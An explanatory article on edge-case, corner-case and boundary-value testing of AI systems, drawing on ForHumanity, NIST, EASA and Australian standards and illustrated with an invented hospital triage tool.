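# Edge-case and extreme-value testing of AI systems

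## What edge-case testing is

Edge-case testing means running a system on the highest and lowest inputs it can receive, and on rare, extreme situations, to find out whether it fails there and whom the failure would hurt. Software engineers did this long before machine learning. If a form accepts ages from 0 to 120, a programmer will try -1, 0, 120 and 121 before 47, because mistakes in ordinary code tend to occur where one rule gives way to another. AI systems need this testing for a second reason. Training fits a model to past examples instead of having someone write its rules by hand. Most of those examples are ordinary, so the model's behavior on the strangest inputs is based on the least evidence.

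### ForHumanity's definition

ForHumanity, a US public charity, gives a definition written for AI systems in guidance dated December 13, 2021. Ryan Carrier founded the charity after 25 years in finance, according to ForHumanity's biographical page *Ryan Carrier*, and made independent audit of AI systems its main work. ForHumanity drafts its audit criteria with a pool of more than 3,200 contributors, according to its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), where "AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous.

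The 2021 guidance covers the accuracy, validity, reliability, robustness and resilience of AI systems. It defines edge-case testing as an internal or external check of how an AI system handles the "highest and lowest in a range of possible values" in extreme situations. The tester uses data gathered for that purpose, called edge-case test data. The guidance gives safety, adverse events and disparate impact as examples, including any that result from a change of scope, nature, context or purpose.

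The parts of this definition are easier to explain with an example. Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool that reads an arriving patient's age, temperature and blood oxygen and assigns the patient to one of three queues: see at once, see within the hour, or can wait. The hospital bought the tool for adults in its emergency department, and a nurse makes the final decision.

For the triage tool, the *highest and lowest values* are the top and bottom of each of the three inputs. The drafters do not say which range they mean by "possible". A thermometer may be able to report temperatures from 0 to 50 °C, a living patient's temperature spans much less, and the tool's input screen may accept a third range.

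*Extreme situations.* A patient with a body temperature of 31 °C will have other abnormal readings too. Someone pulled out of a river, for example, also has cold fingers, which make the clip-on oxygen sensor unreliable. A tester who enters 31 and leaves the other readings at healthy values has tested a boundary value, but probably not a realistic patient. Other hard situations contain no extreme value. Testers call such an awkward combination of ordinary conditions a corner case, and the 2021 wording, taken literally, excludes it.

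Developers commonly test a model on a random sample of past records that they kept out of training. Extreme cases are rare in such a sample because they are rare in the records, so testers have to collect or construct them. ForHumanity wants these examples to come from both inside and outside the organisation, including from people with varied backgrounds and expertise.

*Safety, adverse events, disparate impact.* The sensible reading is that testers should choose data likely to expose these, because all three concern outcomes, even though the grammar makes them examples of test data. Sending the patient from the river to the "can wait" queue is a safety problem whether or not the nurse catches it. An adverse event is harm that has already occurred in use, so testers cannot observe one before release, but past events are a good source of situations to test. Disparate impact is a markedly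 worse outcome for one group under a rule that applies to everyone, whatever the intent. The triage tool might show it by ranking very old patients too low, because a serious infection often gives them only a slight fever.

The hospital might change how it uses the tool without changing the model. For example, it might start using the tool on children, install it in a mountain clinic where healthy people have lower oxygen readings, or let it assign patients to queues without the nurse. A reading that was extreme last month may then be routine, or a routine one extreme, and a mistake that the nurse used to catch may reach the patient.

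### What a test consists of

A test case consists of one input, the starting conditions, and the output the tester expects. The case passes if the system's output matches the expected one. For the triage tool, the input might be a 70-year-old patient with a temperature of 39.5 °C and an oxygen reading of 84%, and the expected output might be the "see at once" queue. Testers call the source of the expected output an *oracle*, such as a written hospital rule, a panel of senior nurses, or the record of what happened to a similar patient.

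For extreme cases, testers often lack a reliable oracle, which is a way to judge whether an output is correct. Few past patients resemble the case, the written rule may not cover it, and nurses may disagree about the answer. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, part of a technical standard for Australian government bodies that use AI, offers some ways to address this. If the same input can produce different outputs, testers can run a case many times and set a threshold for passing. If no specification fixes the right answer, they can compare the system with a reference, which may be an earlier version or the manual process it replaces. They can also check how the output changes when they change the input, a method known as metamorphic testing.

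The last of these is the most useful for extreme values. In the triage example, if a tester lowers any patient's oxygen reading from 92% to 84% and changes nothing else, the urgency must not go down. The tester doesn't need to know the right queue for either version of the patient. However, a tool that sends both versions to "can wait" passes the test. Comparison with a reference can also miss mistakes, because if the old version made the same mistake at the same extreme, the two outputs will agree.

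Testers also need to know a system's *operating limits*, the stated conditions within which it is supposed to work. *Measure*, a chapter of a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that developers define the conditions under which they will validate a system, document its limits, log attempts to use it beyond them, and warn the people who rely on its output when that happens. Suppose the triage tool's limits are patients aged 18 and over, temperatures from 30 to 43 °C, and oxygen readings from 60% to 100%. The tool should pick the right queue for a patient at 30.1 °C, but a patient at 29.9 °C is outside the limits, so it should decline to pick a queue and call the nurse. If it picks one anyway, it has failed even if the queue is correct, because the queue it picks for the next patient outside the limits may be wrong.

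A system's *operational profile* is the set of inputs it receives in a given use, together with how often each occurs. Two hospitals can run the same triage tool under the same limits and have quite different profiles, because one sees a dangerously cold patient a few times each winter and the other, in a ski town, sees several a week.

### How a good average hides a failing pocket

The profile matters because most headline test results are averages over it. Here is the arithmetic for the invented tool. Of 10,000 patients, 50 arrive with a temperature below 35 °C. The tool picks the right queue for 98% of the other 9,950 and for only 20 of the 50 cold ones, which is 40%. Overall accuracy is each group's accuracy weighted by its share of patients:

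0.995 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.977

So the hospital sees "97.7% accurate" for a tool that is wrong for most hypothermic patients. Sending all 50 of them to the right queue would raise the figure only to 98.0%. A difference that small is easy to put down to chance, and a developer trying to raise the average would gain more from other work.

A smaller test can miss cold patients entirely. If the developer draws 200 patients at random, the chance that none of them is cold is 0.995 raised to the power 200, or about 37%. If the ski-town hospital installs the tool and 5% of its patients are that cold, accuracy there drops to 95.1% with no change to the tool.

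NIST makes the same point more generally, saying that risk management can be more reliable when measurement goes beyond averages or concentrates on "pockets of failures" where the consequences may be serious. ForHumanity goes further and lists examining accuracy only in the aggregate as insufficient audit evidence, although in that passage it is discussing protected groups (those that discrimination law covers) and their intersections, not extreme inputs specifically.

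With only 50 patients in the pocket, however, a measured 40% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, and a tester who checks enough small pockets will find some that look terrible by luck. This is a reason to decide in advance which pockets matter and then gather more cases there, rather than to rely on the average.

### Who asks for it, and how firmly

ForHumanity took edge-case testing and source-code checks from software testing. It took adverse-event tracking from healthcare and clinical trials, and safety testing from transport, nuclear energy and hazardous chemicals. Red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, came from information security, and monitoring methods came from cloud services and finance. ForHumanity combined these traditions because AI systems are used in all these fields and affect people directly, while each tradition alone covers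 only some of the ways things go wrong.

An organisation that follows the ForHumanity guidance sets up a Testing and Evaluation Committee, or gives the job to one designated person. This committee works alongside the algorithmic risk and ethics committees. Edge-case testing falls under stress testing. The committee "should consider" doing it periodically, for safety, on both the model alone and the whole system, and with variables for at-risk protected groups included. But it "shall" act to reduce the risks that the tests reveal, and "shall" send the results and test examples to the algorithmic risk committee. The testing committee includes any remaining risk in a report it prepares at least quarterly.

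In documents of this kind, "shall" marks a duty and "should" a recommendation. On that reading, the follow-up is compulsory but the testing is not, so an organisation that never tests edge cases has nothing to mitigate or report. Under the main criteria, however, the quarterly report "shall" include risks from stress testing. The guidance also grades audit evidence as mature, sufficient or insufficient. For a "sufficient" grade, a half-yearly report is enough, and stress testing moves to a list from which the committee should consider "some" items. An organisation could plausibly earn that grade without much edge-case testing.

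ForHumanity's current glossary, *Definitions*, no longer has an entry for edge-case testing. Its 2026 procurement guidance instead puts extreme examples inside what it calls an Inclusivity Risk Assessment, a process for examining training data. The examples now include boundary values, "black swans" (rare events that nobody foresaw), "fat tails" (extremes that occur more often than a bell curve would predict), and cases where expected relationships between variables do not hold. This range is broader than the 2021 definition, which covered the highest and lowest values, and it includes corner cases. The guidance also gives a reason for considering extremes, which the earlier definition did not. Most algorithms by their nature look for the best fit, and "Edge-in" thinking is supposed to counterbalance that. Under the guidance, buyers should also check that a vendor's test plan covers the whole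 acceptable range of scope, nature, context and purpose.

NIST suggests stress tests under likely conditions such as heavy load, tests designed with experts in the field to go beyond the system's known limitations, and tests that recreate the conditions of past incidents and near misses. It also recommends chaos engineering, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. It advises developers to then record the range of conditions under which they have shown that the system fails safely, and to try to widen that range over time. For the triage tool, the record might state that it declines and calls the nurse at every temperature tested from 20 to 30 °C, and when the oxygen sensor drops out.

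The playbook accompanies NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST describes the playbook's suggestions as voluntary, and says it is neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and NIST will update the playbook once that revision is done. The advice on stress testing doesn't involve any of those subjects. It is harder to guess whether the playbook will keep its advice to break results down by race, age and gender.

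Australia uses the firmest language. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. Agencies must test the reliability of an AI system's output through stress testing over an extended period, simulated edge cases, and operation under extreme conditions. They must also test safety measures by injecting faults and feeding the system incorrect or harmful inputs, and they must test again periodically after deployment. The standard only recommends deliberate attack by a red team and regression testing, which means repeating tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. An addendum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, leaves the existing requirements in force, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use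 of agentic AI*.

The "must" applies only to agencies that adopt the standard. Government policy strongly recommends that they do, as the professional body ACS (2025) told its members that December. The criterion on edge cases is one sentence with no explanatory note, and the standard's list of key terms doesn't include "edge case". An agency could therefore comply on paper whether it tested three unusual inputs or three thousand.

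## Edge cases, corner cases, outliers and attacks

Most definitions of an edge case come from people who test self-driving cars, and they disagree about what the case is at the edge of. It could be the traffic a fleet will meet, the range of a measurement, or the model's training data. What a tester needs to test depends on which of these they choose.

### Rare for a driver, weekly for a fleet

Several later definitions of "edge case" build on one by the safety engineer Phil Koopman and his co-authors Kane and Black, which Safe Autonomy's blog page *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) reprints. They define an edge case as a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention" before a vehicle can deal with it reasonably and safely. "Rare" is relative, and covers situations that the designers left out of the requirements but that will come up often enough across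 a fully deployed fleet to be a problem.

Some invented figures show how much the fleet matters. Suppose an event happens once per million miles, and a fleet drives two million miles a week:

2,000,000 miles per week × 1 event per 1,000,000 miles = 2 events per week

That is 104 a year. Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing Edge Cases*, puts the average driver's distance at 13,000 km (roughly 8,100 miles) a year and 700,000 km (roughly 435,000 miles) in a lifetime. At that rate, one driver would wait about 124 years on average for the event. If such events occur independently, about two in three drivers will never encounter it.

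These events may not occur independently. Koopman, Kane and Black point to clock changes, blizzards and Halloween, which affect many vehicles at once. If the cars fail to recognise someone in a costume as a person, most of the year's 104 events could happen on a single evening, leaving no time to fix the fault after the first.

The total also doesn't show how many kinds of event there are. A thousand kinds, each occurring once per billion miles, add up to the same two events a week, and fixing one kind prevents only a thousandth of them. This is why the three engineers doubt that fixing edge cases as they arise will improve safety much if there are very many kinds.

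Their definition has the odd consequence, which they acknowledge, that a case stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it. That suits designers who are looking for what they have missed, but it is awkward for testers who want to repeat last year's edge cases, because strictly speaking those no longer qualify.

### One value or several

According to the survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), Vater and colleagues extended this account in 2023 to include novelty, because something new on the roads may need design attention even if it isn't rare. They also separated edge cases from corner cases by the number of parameters involved (measurable conditions such as visibility or speed). In an edge case, one parameter reaches an extreme, as in exceptionally thick fog. A corner case combines conditions that are each normal,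 such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking.

Rahmani and colleagues adopt this definition, but their final wording omits the one-parameter condition. Their survey covers both edge cases and corner cases because other researchers use the terms interchangeably. Their wording also drops the requirement that designers missed the case, which is an improvement for testing because an edge case can remain one after someone has dealt with it.

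Standards bodies also count parameters, but they disagree on whether each value in a corner case must be rare by itself. AIN's *EASA Provides More Guidance on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2024) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. EASA calls a situation an edge case if its value on one parameter of the operating limits is rare, and a corner case if its values on at least two parameters are each rare.

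The British Standards Institution (BSI) defines "corner case" in two ways in its industry vocabulary, *Connected and automated mobility* (2023). The entry for the term requires a rare combination of values, while a note under "edge case" describes a combination of rare values. The first version was clearer. According to BSI's *Corner case* (2020), the January 2020 definition required each value to be within the system's capabilities, with only the combination being rare and challenging. BSI dropped that wording by June. It has since issued a sixth version of the vocabulary. Koskinen and Barnard (2021) quote another meaning from engineering, in which several conditions reach extreme levels at once but each stays within its specified range.

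Koopman, Kane and Black's example of a corner case is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the way. In Helsinki in February, none of these four conditions need be rare, so EASA's definition of a corner case would exclude the situation even if the combination were rare. Koopman, Kane and Black would still count it as a corner case, but they would count it as an edge case only if the combination were infrequent and caused some new difficulty for the system.

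### Missing from the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to defining these cases by example. An earlier scheme listed a traffic jam as an anomaly, they note, although some commercial systems drive themselves only in traffic jams. Their own definition ignores what people find difficult and looks at the training data. A new input *x* with correct label *y* is a corner case if and only if

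P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the examples in the training set. They distinguish a new object in a familiar scene from a change to the whole input, such as fog. For a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather or airplanes, both fog and an airplane on the road would qualify.

Taken literally, the formula makes nearly every new photograph a corner case, because any image outside a finite set has zero probability under that set. In practice, Schmidt and colleagues estimate the density, for example from the distance between a new image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. Someone still has to choose the distance beyond which an image counts as a corner case.

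By this definition, a case stops being a corner case once developers collect it and add it to the training set. But adding an example doesn't guarantee that the model learns from it. Koopman makes this point in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, citing a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

By 2026 Koopman had moved towards the training-data view. He now argues that the useful definition of an edge case for safety is anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. Heavy parkas, for example, are an edge case for a model trained only in summer. He also holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by a self-driving vehicle means by definition that it has met an edge case. That definition is hard to use in testing, because testers could never find that a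 system fails on ordinary inputs or list the edge cases before the mistakes happen.

### Extreme and rare are different properties

"Extreme" describes where a value lies in a range, and "rare" describes how often it occurs. Three of these four examples come from the invented triage tool.

| | Common in use | Rare in use |
|---|---|---|
| At or near the end of a range | An oxygen field left blank, which the software sends on as 0 | A patient with a temperature of 31 °C |
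| Well inside the range | A 45-year-old with a temperature of 37 °C and 97% oxygen | Ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road, all at once |

A tester who tries only the highest and lowest values will cover the top row but miss the rare combination at the bottom right. A tester who looks for unusual patients will probably miss the blank field, even though the tool may receive one dozens of times a day.

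Ordinary software testing has long dealt with the top row, where frequency hardly matters. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026), a paper on analysing program logic, counts part of a program's behaviour as an edge case if it has any of five properties: an exact threshold (such as x = 10 rather than x > 10), a condition with three or more parts that must all hold, a counterintuitive result, a safety violation, or a departure from the common case, such as a sensor failure. Only the last has much to do with frequency.

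Values in the middle of a range can also be rare in a model's training data. An oxygen reading of 80% is halfway between the triage tool's limits of 60% and 100%, yet few patients have one. Koopman gives the example of a model trained on plenty of data from dry roads and wet ones, which may include nothing in between. The model could treat a damp road as either.

### Anomalies, outliers and attacks

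Rahmani and colleagues consider it inaccurate to use "anomaly" as another word for edge case, as people often do. An anomaly is data that deviates significantly from what is expected. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly, but it creates no difficulty for the car. Conversely, high speed, poor visibility and a sharp turn can be dangerous together even when no single reading is unusual.

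"Outlier" has two conflicting meanings. In the statistical sense, which Koskinen and Barnard quote from a NIST handbook, it is an observation at an abnormal distance from the others in a sample, and the analyst decides what counts as abnormal. EASA uses the word for data that falls outside the operating limits on at least one parameter. A patient with a body temperature of 31 °C is an outlier in the statistical sense but not in EASA's, because the triage tool's limits start at 30 °C.

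EASA also defines the opposite problem, an *inlier*, as a wrong value that falls within the limits. If a nurse types a pulse of 72 into the oxygen field, the tool receives a plausible reading of 72% and does not decline.

Machine-learning researchers call an input *out of distribution* if it comes from a different source or set of conditions than the training data. Such an input can look very strange, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns that an edge case may differ only slightly from familiar data and still lead a model to recommend something unsafe. A filter that rejects strange-looking inputs could let such a case through.

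Dangerous situations can also be common. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, define a critical scenario by its potential to cause harm. Driving close behind another car on a highway is a common way to get into such a scenario.

An adversarial input differs from all of these because somebody made it on purpose. EASA describes an attacker looking for small changes to an input that cause large changes in the output. Its example is someone projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid warns the pilot about an object that isn't there. For the triage tool, a patient might hold the thermometer against a cup of hot tea to get into a faster queue, producing a reading of 39 °C, which is neither extreme nor rare.

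The past frequency of an input is a poor guide to how often attackers will use it. An input that has never occurred by accident can occur every day once people discover that it works. Rahmani and colleagues observe that attacks can create new edge cases, and that natural edge cases may give attackers a weakness to exploit.

### Four hard cases

*E-scooters* were new at first, but in many places they did not stay rare for long. The 2019 definition fits them badly because it emphasizes rarity, and Vater and colleagues added novelty with such cases in mind. Definitions based on parameters work no better unless someone has already thought to include the type of road user. EASA uses a separate word, "novelty", for data that is inside the limits as written but would be outside them if the limits included a missing parameter. The training-data definition is the simplest to apply, since e-scooters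 qualify until the developers have collected enough examples of them.

The *strange object far from the road* is the reverse case. Schmidt and colleagues would count it, because the training set contains nothing like it. It doesn't count under the fleet definition as long as the car ignores it, because it then needs no special handling. If the car brakes hard for it on a highway, the object does need design attention, and the tester can find this out only by running the test.

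Self-driving fleets in large cities regularly encounter wheelchair users, and if a car can't recognise them, its designers have missed a basic requirement. But some ways of using a wheelchair are less common. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), describes a researcher's test with images of a friend who propels herself backwards with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the intersection, where it would have hit her. The test shows that a model can miss a person who moves in an unfamiliar way, even though people and wheelchairs are both familiar objects. DREDF calls evidence of this kind anecdotal, and one test can't show how common the failure is.

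The *patient aged 104* has a single value that is both extreme and rare, so EASA and BSI would call this an edge case. Koopman, Kane and Black would agree only if the triage tool needs special design work to handle such a patient. Under the training-data definition, the patient might not be an edge case if the training records include a few centenarians. Those records would not help if an old hospital database keeps only the last two digits of a patient's age and passes 104 to the tool as 4. That fault is in ordinary code, and only a test that starts from the database would find it.

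### Calling people edge cases

The last two examples are people, and some designers object to the label for that reason. *Identify “stress cases” and design with compassion* (2016) describes a talk in which Eric Meyer argues that calling someone's use of a product an edge case marginalises that person and amounts to choosing not to care. Meyer prefers "stress case", as does the design organisation Superbloom. In *What are stress cases?*, Superbloom objects that "edge case" sounds like something that seldom happens, when such situations happen all the time. The data scientist Hilary Mason expressed the worry from the user's side in the remark that gave *You do not want to be an edge case* (2015) its title.

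The attitude they object to appeared in a 2010 column in MSDN, Microsoft's developer magazine, which advised programmers to make the main case work smoothly and "fix edge cases only as they arise". It made an exception for life-critical software, such as that used in air traffic control and chemotherapy. The advice was probably sound for most office programs, but it fails people whose needs are treated as edge cases, because they can't use the product at all until somebody complains.

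One reply is that rarity describes the data, not the person. Koopman's 2026 definition supports this, because it counts wheelchair users as an edge case if the training set contains few of them, however common they are in the world. The label then identifies a gap that the developer should fill. The reply is right about what the term means, but it doesn't excuse the developer, who chose what data to collect. Koopman also complains that companies use "edge case" to deflect embarrassing news stories, which is similar to Meyer's objection.

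Superbloom defines a "stress case" as an aspect of a person or context pushed to an extreme, but someone crossing the street in a wheelchair on a dry afternoon is not extreme. Changing the term also would not add wheelchair users to the training data. It is more useful to name the situation and the system together, as in "this model on people who move backwards", and to check separately whether some groups get worse results.

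### The terms from here on

- An *edge case* is a situation that is extreme or rare in use and still needs deliberate handling. It remains an edge case after engineers have handled it, so that testers can go back to it. The term applies to situations, never to people.
- A *corner case* is a combination of conditions, each ordinary alone, that is rare or difficult together. If it is rare and needs deliberate handling, it is also an edge case.
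- A *boundary value* is the highest or lowest value of a range, or a value just inside or outside it.
- An *anomaly* is an input that departs markedly from what is normal, whether or not the departure matters.
- An *outlier* is a value far from the others in a sample. Data that EASA would call an outlier is simply "outside the operating limits".
- An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has built or altered to make the system go wrong.

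## Choosing the highest and lowest values

The triage tool has only three inputs, but they allow too many combinations for a tester to ask a nurse about each one. There are 131 possible temperatures from 30.0 to 43.0 °C in tenths of a degree, 41 whole-number oxygen readings from 60% to 100%, and 103 ages from 18 to 120, which makes 553,213 combinations. (The tool's limits don't include a maximum age, so 120 is an assumption.) Software testers reduce the number of cases with two old methods, equivalence partitioning and boundary-value analysis. Both depend on how people write code, which is a problem when a model has learned its rules from data.

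### Partitions and their edges

Equivalence partitioning means sorting the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then testing one member of each group. In StickyMinds' *Using equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis black box testing*, a tester recalls a team that had to check a change that raised a maximum age from 80 to 85. The first plan was to test every age from 0 to 110, at about an hour per test, but the tester proposed six tests instead.

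Suppose the invented hospital used a hand-written program before buying the AI tool. The program labelled patients with oxygen below 90% "see at once", those from 90% to 94% "see within the hour", and the rest "can wait". A tester using partitions might try 75%, 92% and 98%. If the program handles 75% correctly, it should also handle 74% correctly, because both readings follow the same path through the code.

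Now suppose the programmer typed "90 or below" where the hospital's rule is "below 90". Patients at exactly 90% go to the wrong queue, and all three tests still pass. The course notes *Boundary-Value Analysis* call this kind of fault a *boundary shift*. The tester can catch it by testing 90, the number in the rule, and 89, its nearest neighbour on the other side, which the notes call the *on point* and the *off point*. The test at 90 exposes the fault, because the program outputs "see at once" where the rule requires "within the hour".

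Faults are common at boundaries because that is where "if" statements and loops change what a program does. A programmer may be unsure which side the boundary value belongs on, or may write the comparison wrongly. Neate's *Boundary Value Analysis* adds miscounted loops and forgetting to count from zero. Other mistakes are unrelated to boundaries. For example, using `left + right / 2` to average two numbers gives wrong answers almost everywhere, because the computer divides before it adds. A test at the boundary will usually catch that mistake too, but a test in the middle of a partition can't catch a shifted boundary.

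The experimental evidence for this argument is mixed. According to the review in *Automated black-box boundary value detection*, Hamlet and Taylor found in 1990 that random testing did at least as well as partition testing. But in 1997 Reid found that boundary-value analysis beat both random testing and plain partitioning on a real software project. In a 2019 comparison of tests generated from formal models, the best mixture put half the tests on boundaries and half inside the partitions.

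Boundaries that involve two inputs need more care. Suppose the hospital's rule lowers the oxygen cut-off steadily with age, from 94% at age 20 to 90% at age 100, but the programmer used 92% for everyone. The rule and the program agree at age 60, so no test at that age can reveal the error, however close it is to the cut-off. The course notes recommend two on points as far apart as possible, here ages 20 and 100, with an off point about midway between them.

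Language models now write many of these tests, and they tend to leave out edge-case values. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 tests for 895 complicated Java functions. Where a negative number was a relevant input, the tests tried one in only 23.8% of cases. They tried null (a missing value) in 34.8% of relevant cases and empty inputs in 38.8%, compared with more than 93% for true/false inputs. The usual measure of thoroughness, the share of the code that the tests run, can hide this gap because an ordinary value and an extreme one may run the same lines.

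### Thirteen tests or 343

For the AI tool there are no written cut-offs between queues, so the tester starts from the operating limits. These are the values for each input:

| | Just below | Minimum | Just above | Ordinary | Just below | Maximum | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 17 | 18 | 19 | 45 | 119 | 120 | 121 |
| Temperature (°C) | 29.9 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 37.0 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 |
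| Oxygen (%) | 59 | 60 | 61 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 101 |

When a specification sets no maximum age, someone has to choose one for the tests. *DSpec2Test* (2026), a tool that generates tests from formal specifications, uses -100 and 100 by default when a number has no stated limit. Age tests that stop at 100 would miss the 104-year-old patient whose age the old database recorded as 4.

In the basic method, the tester keeps all inputs but one at their ordinary values and sets the remaining one in turn to its minimum, its maximum and the values just inside them. This takes four tests per input, plus one with every input at its ordinary value. Adding the values just outside the limits makes six tests per input. The correct response to those outside values is to decline and call the nurse. A more thorough tester tries every combination of values, so each additional input multiplies the number of tests.

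| Method | Tests for *n* inputs | 3 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme at a time | 4n + 1 | 13 | 81 |
| The same, with invalid values | 6n + 1 | 19 | 121 |
| All combinations | 5^n | 125 | about 9.5 × 10^13 |
| All combinations, with invalid values | 7^n | 343 | about 8.0 × 10^16 |

At a thousand tests a second, all the valid combinations of twenty inputs would take about 3,000 years.

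Testing one extreme at a time relies on what Neate calls the *critical fault assumption*, that failures rarely require two faults at once. It also assumes that the inputs are independent. Patient data doesn't fit the second assumption well. The person pulled from the river has both a low temperature and a bad oxygen signal, and none of the 13 tests combines them.

Testing more combinations doesn't always fix this. Neate works through a program that takes a date and returns the next day's. Combining days 1, 2, 15, 30 and 31 with five months and five years gives 125 tests. Several are for impossible dates such as February 30, but none are for February 28 or 29, when the program has to check whether it is a leap year. A larger set of 343 tests, which adds days 0 and 32, still omits both dates. Lecture slides from York University also say that testing all combinations often produces many tests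 that find few bugs, and recommend using the tester's intuition to pick special values.

### Testing combinations a few at a time

The usual compromise is *t-way* testing, which covers every combination of values for any *t* inputs without covering every combination of all of them. With *t* = 2 it is called pairwise testing. Here is a pairwise set for the triage tool, using only the lowest and highest valid values:

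| Patient | Age | Temperature (°C) | Oxygen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 18 | 43 | 100 |
| C | 120 | 30 | 100 |
| D | 120 | 43 | 60 |

There are eight ways to combine these values, and four patients are enough to include every pair. For example, patient D has both a high temperature and low oxygen. But no patient in the table is very old, very cold and low on oxygen, so these tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

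The support for stopping at a small *t* comes from studies of software failures. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two inputs caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three, four or more. A typical two-input fault might appear only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. If that holds for a given program, covering all six-way combinations would catch everything that exhaustive testing would, provided the tester chose the right values for each input. NIST describes four-way to six-way testing as, within reason, "effectively exhaustive".

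Testers arrange the tests in a *covering array*, a table with one row per test and one column per input. If each input has *v* values, any *t* columns must contain all v^t possible settings somewhere among their rows. Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays*, give the approximate number of rows that is always enough for *k* inputs:

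t × v^t × log(vk)

One can derive this by choosing tests at random. A random test contains a particular setting of *t* inputs with probability 1/v^t, so the chance that *N* tests all miss it is at most e^(-N/v^t). At most (vk)^t settings need to be covered. Once *N* exceeds the formula's value (with a natural logarithm), the expected number of missed settings is below one, so some collection of *N* tests must cover every setting.

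For twenty inputs with five values each, the formula gives about 230 tests for all pairs, 11,500 for all four-way combinations and 430,000 for all six-way ones. A computer can manage these numbers. Adding inputs adds few tests, because the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but adding values per input adds many. NIST advises using fewer than about ten values per input and reports test sets for more than 2,000 inputs.

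The six-factor pattern probably doesn't carry over to learned models. In ordinary code, a fault usually causes a failure when a few written conditions are all true. A neural network typically combines all its inputs into every output. It might put a patient in the wrong queue because twenty slightly unusual readings each moved the score a little, with no pair or group of six responsible. Pairwise testing can still reach unusual patients with relatively few tests, but a clean result doesn't justify calling the testing of a learned model "exhaustive".

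### Does passing at both ends cover the middle?

For some functions, good behavior at both ends of a range guarantees good behavior in between. Testing extremes would be much more powerful if this were true in general.

A function is *monotone* in an input if raising that input never reverses the direction in which the output moves. Say an urgency score never rises as oxygen rises. Then for any reading *s* from 60 to 100,

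score(100) ≤ score(s) ≤ score(60)

and the two end tests bound everything between them. With many inputs, two tests are still enough: one with every input at its least urgent end and one with every input at its most urgent end. However, this guarantees only that the score stays within bounds. If the tool correctly chooses "see at once" at 60% and "can wait" at 100%, it must switch somewhere in between, and the end tests don't reveal whether it switches at 90% or at a disastrous 70%.

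Temperature can't work this way, because patients are in danger when they are very cold and when they are very hot. A plausible score is lowest near 37 °C and rises on both sides, such as (T - 37)², which gives 49 at 30 °C, 0 at 37 °C and 36 at 43 °C. This function is *convex*: a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a convex function on the range from *a* to *b*, and any *w* between 0 and 1,

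f(wa + (1 - w)b) ≤ w f(a) + (1 - w) f(b) ≤ the larger of f(a) and f(b)

A convex function reaches its maximum at an end of the input range, but its minimum can be anywhere in the range. Testing the ends therefore helps an engineer who must show that a drug dose never exceeds a limit. In triage, the most dangerous mistake is a score that is too low, and testing the ends of a convex function doesn't show how low the score can go. Testing also gets harder with more inputs. With n inputs, the maximum is at one of the 2^n corners where every input is at an end of its range. Three inputs give 8 corners, and twenty give 1,048,576.

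Training doesn't guarantee either property. Here is an invented score for a 45-year-old with a normal temperature, where *s* is the oxygen reading and r(z) means *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise:

score = 10 - 0.4 r(s - 60) + r(s - 80) - 1.4 r(s - 90)

A neural network with three hidden units can compute this. Let the tool choose "see at once" for scores of 6 or more, "within the hour" from 3 up to 6, and "can wait" below 3. The basic method tests oxygen at 60, 61, 97, 99 and 100, where the scores are 10, 9.6, 2.4, 0.8 and 0. All five patients go to sensible queues. The complete picture is alarming:

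| Oxygen reading | Queue |
|---|---|
| 60–70% | See at once |
| 71–77% | Within the hour |
| 78–81% | Can wait |
| 82–86% | Within the hour |
| 87–92% | See at once |
| 93–96% | Within the hour |
| 97–100% | Can wait |

A patient with an oxygen reading of 80% is in serious danger but scores 2 and waits. Testing all 125 combinations, or all 343, wouldn't reveal this dip because none includes an oxygen reading between 61% and 97%. Such a dip might occur if the developers had few records of patients with readings near 80%.

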